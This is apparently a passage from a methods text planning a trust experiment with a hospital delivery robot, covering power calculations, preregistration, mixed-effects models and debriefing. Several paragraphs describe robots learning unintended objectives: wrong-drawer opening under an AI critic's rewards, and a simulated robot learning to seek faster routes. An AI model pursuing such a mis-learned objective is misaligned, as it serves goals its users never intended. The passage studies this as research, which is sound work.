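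Corrections from 12 people confirmed that a robot that learned from every push would learn things nobody intended. Bobu and colleagues' remedy compares the effort of a push with the least effort that would have caused the same change:

β = *k* ÷ (2 × (actual effort − least effort))

Here effort is the squared size of the push and *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Suppose *k* is 7 and the actual effort is 10. If the least effort is 9, β is 3.5, so the robot's interpretation of the push is probably right. If the least effort is 2, β falls to 0.44, and the robot should learn little from the push. Using β this way reduced unintended learning in a study with people and a real robot arm. An experiment on trust could omit this safeguard so that unintended learning happens more often. Participants would know exactly what they had meant to teach the robot, though some might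 blame themselves for the result.

*CriticHack* (2026) describes a newer source of learned errors, in robots trained with a second AI model that scores their performance from camera images. Training a robot to open a drawer raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. In a stacking task, the researchers predicted which of three arrangements of objects would cause trouble, and training raised wrong-object stacks in that arrangement from 20 to 69 percent. The drawer problem also appeared on a physical robot. Recordings of such robots could replace the staged mistakes in a wrong-task study.

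The delivery robot could learn its wrong objective too. The researchers would reward it in simulation for disturbing few people, but always put parked beds in the corridor with the most people. Some of the resulting robots would probably learn to look for the faster route instead. The researchers could identify these robots by moving the beds and the people separately. The learned program should choose only the corridor and leave the driving to the usual software, because a robot that had also learned to drive badly would look unskilled.

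### How many people?

For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 percent, which is the chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if it exists.

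A study needs 63 people per group to reliably detect an effect of half a standard deviation, or 64 after a small correction to the formula. It needs about 175 per group for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. With 22 per group, as in the comparison of human and robot partners on the military missions, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 0.86 standard deviations or more.

The study needs more participants if some of them miss the mismatch. Suppose the mismatch lowers trust by 0.5 standard deviations among people who notice it, but 42 percent miss it, as with the thermos video. The average effect is then 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.29, and the study needs about 187 people per group, compared with 64 if everyone notices. If only 10 percent miss it, 78 per group are enough.

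With 128 people in the mock ward, 64 would be in the matching groups and 64 in the mismatched ones. That is enough to detect an effect of 0.5 on trust if nearly everyone notices the mismatch, or a drop from 80 to about 57 percent in the share of people choosing the robot. The researchers should recruit 152 people to allow for 15 percent of sessions going wrong.

This sample is too small to show whether legible motion changes the effect of a mismatch, because that requires comparing two differences, each of which is uncertain. If the mismatch lowered trust by half a standard deviation more with one kind of motion than with the other, detecting this would take about 126 people in each of the four groups, or 504 in all. The researchers could run that comparison online with videos and use the real ward mainly to test the effect of the mismatch.

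Researchers should be careful about using video studies to estimate the size of an in-person effect. Hauser and colleagues calculated from their online video study that 22 people would give 95 percent power in person. But each online participant saw all four videos, which removes much of the variation between people from the comparison. In person, each participant saw only one version of the robot. If the effect is calculated using the ordinary variation in the online scores, *d* is about 0.93, and the same power would require about 31 people per group.

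### Settling the analysis in advance

Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can easily find a comparison that looks significant. Preregistration prevents this by having them publish a dated plan before they start. For the mock ward, the plan would name the main outcome (the change in benevolence ratings between trips 4 and 6), the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone and the exact tests. Preregistration also makes failed predictions visible. Guo predicted in advance that people would lose more trust in a robot than in a human after a mistake, and found the opposite.

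If the researchers instead want three equally important outcomes, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.017, and raises the number of participants needed from 64 to 84 per group. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.017, the next with 0.025 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, only the smallest is significant, because the test stops when 0.03 exceeds 0.025.

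The repeated trust ratings need a model that recognises which ones came from the same person. A mixed-effects model does this by giving each participant their own starting level:

trust = *a* + *b* × mismatch + *c* × after + *d* × (mismatch × after) + *u* + error

In this model, "mismatch" is 1 for participants in the mismatched groups and 0 for the others, and "after" is 1 for ratings made after the route changed. The term *u* is how much more or less trusting a participant is than average. The researchers want to estimate *d*, the extra change in trust caused by the mismatch (not the effect size above). They can add terms for legible motion in the same way.

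Ignoring *u* would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If each of the 128 participants answered four times, they would give 512 ratings. But if ratings from the same person correlate at 0.5, a comparison between groups would be only as precise as one based on 512 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 205, independent ratings.

### What participants are entitled to know

The experiment works only if participants do not know in advance that the robot may pursue a different objective. The researchers can limit the deception by telling participants at the start that they will learn the full purpose at the end, and that they can stop at any time without losing their payment. The experiment should not involve real patients or medicines.

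An experiment would require less deception if the robot had learned the wrong objective than if it had been programmed with it. The researchers could truthfully tell participants that they had trained the robot to disturb few people. With the programmed version, the same instruction is false for half of the participants.

In Guo's debriefing, participants learned that the partner's mistake had been deliberate. In the mock ward, the researchers should also tell participants what the robot was pursuing, why they withheld this, and that it was reasonable either to suspect the robot or to miss the change. Participants in the matching groups need an explanation too, since some may have wrongly concluded that a considerate robot was ignoring them. The researchers should refund anyone who paid for the porter, then ask everyone again for permission to use their data.
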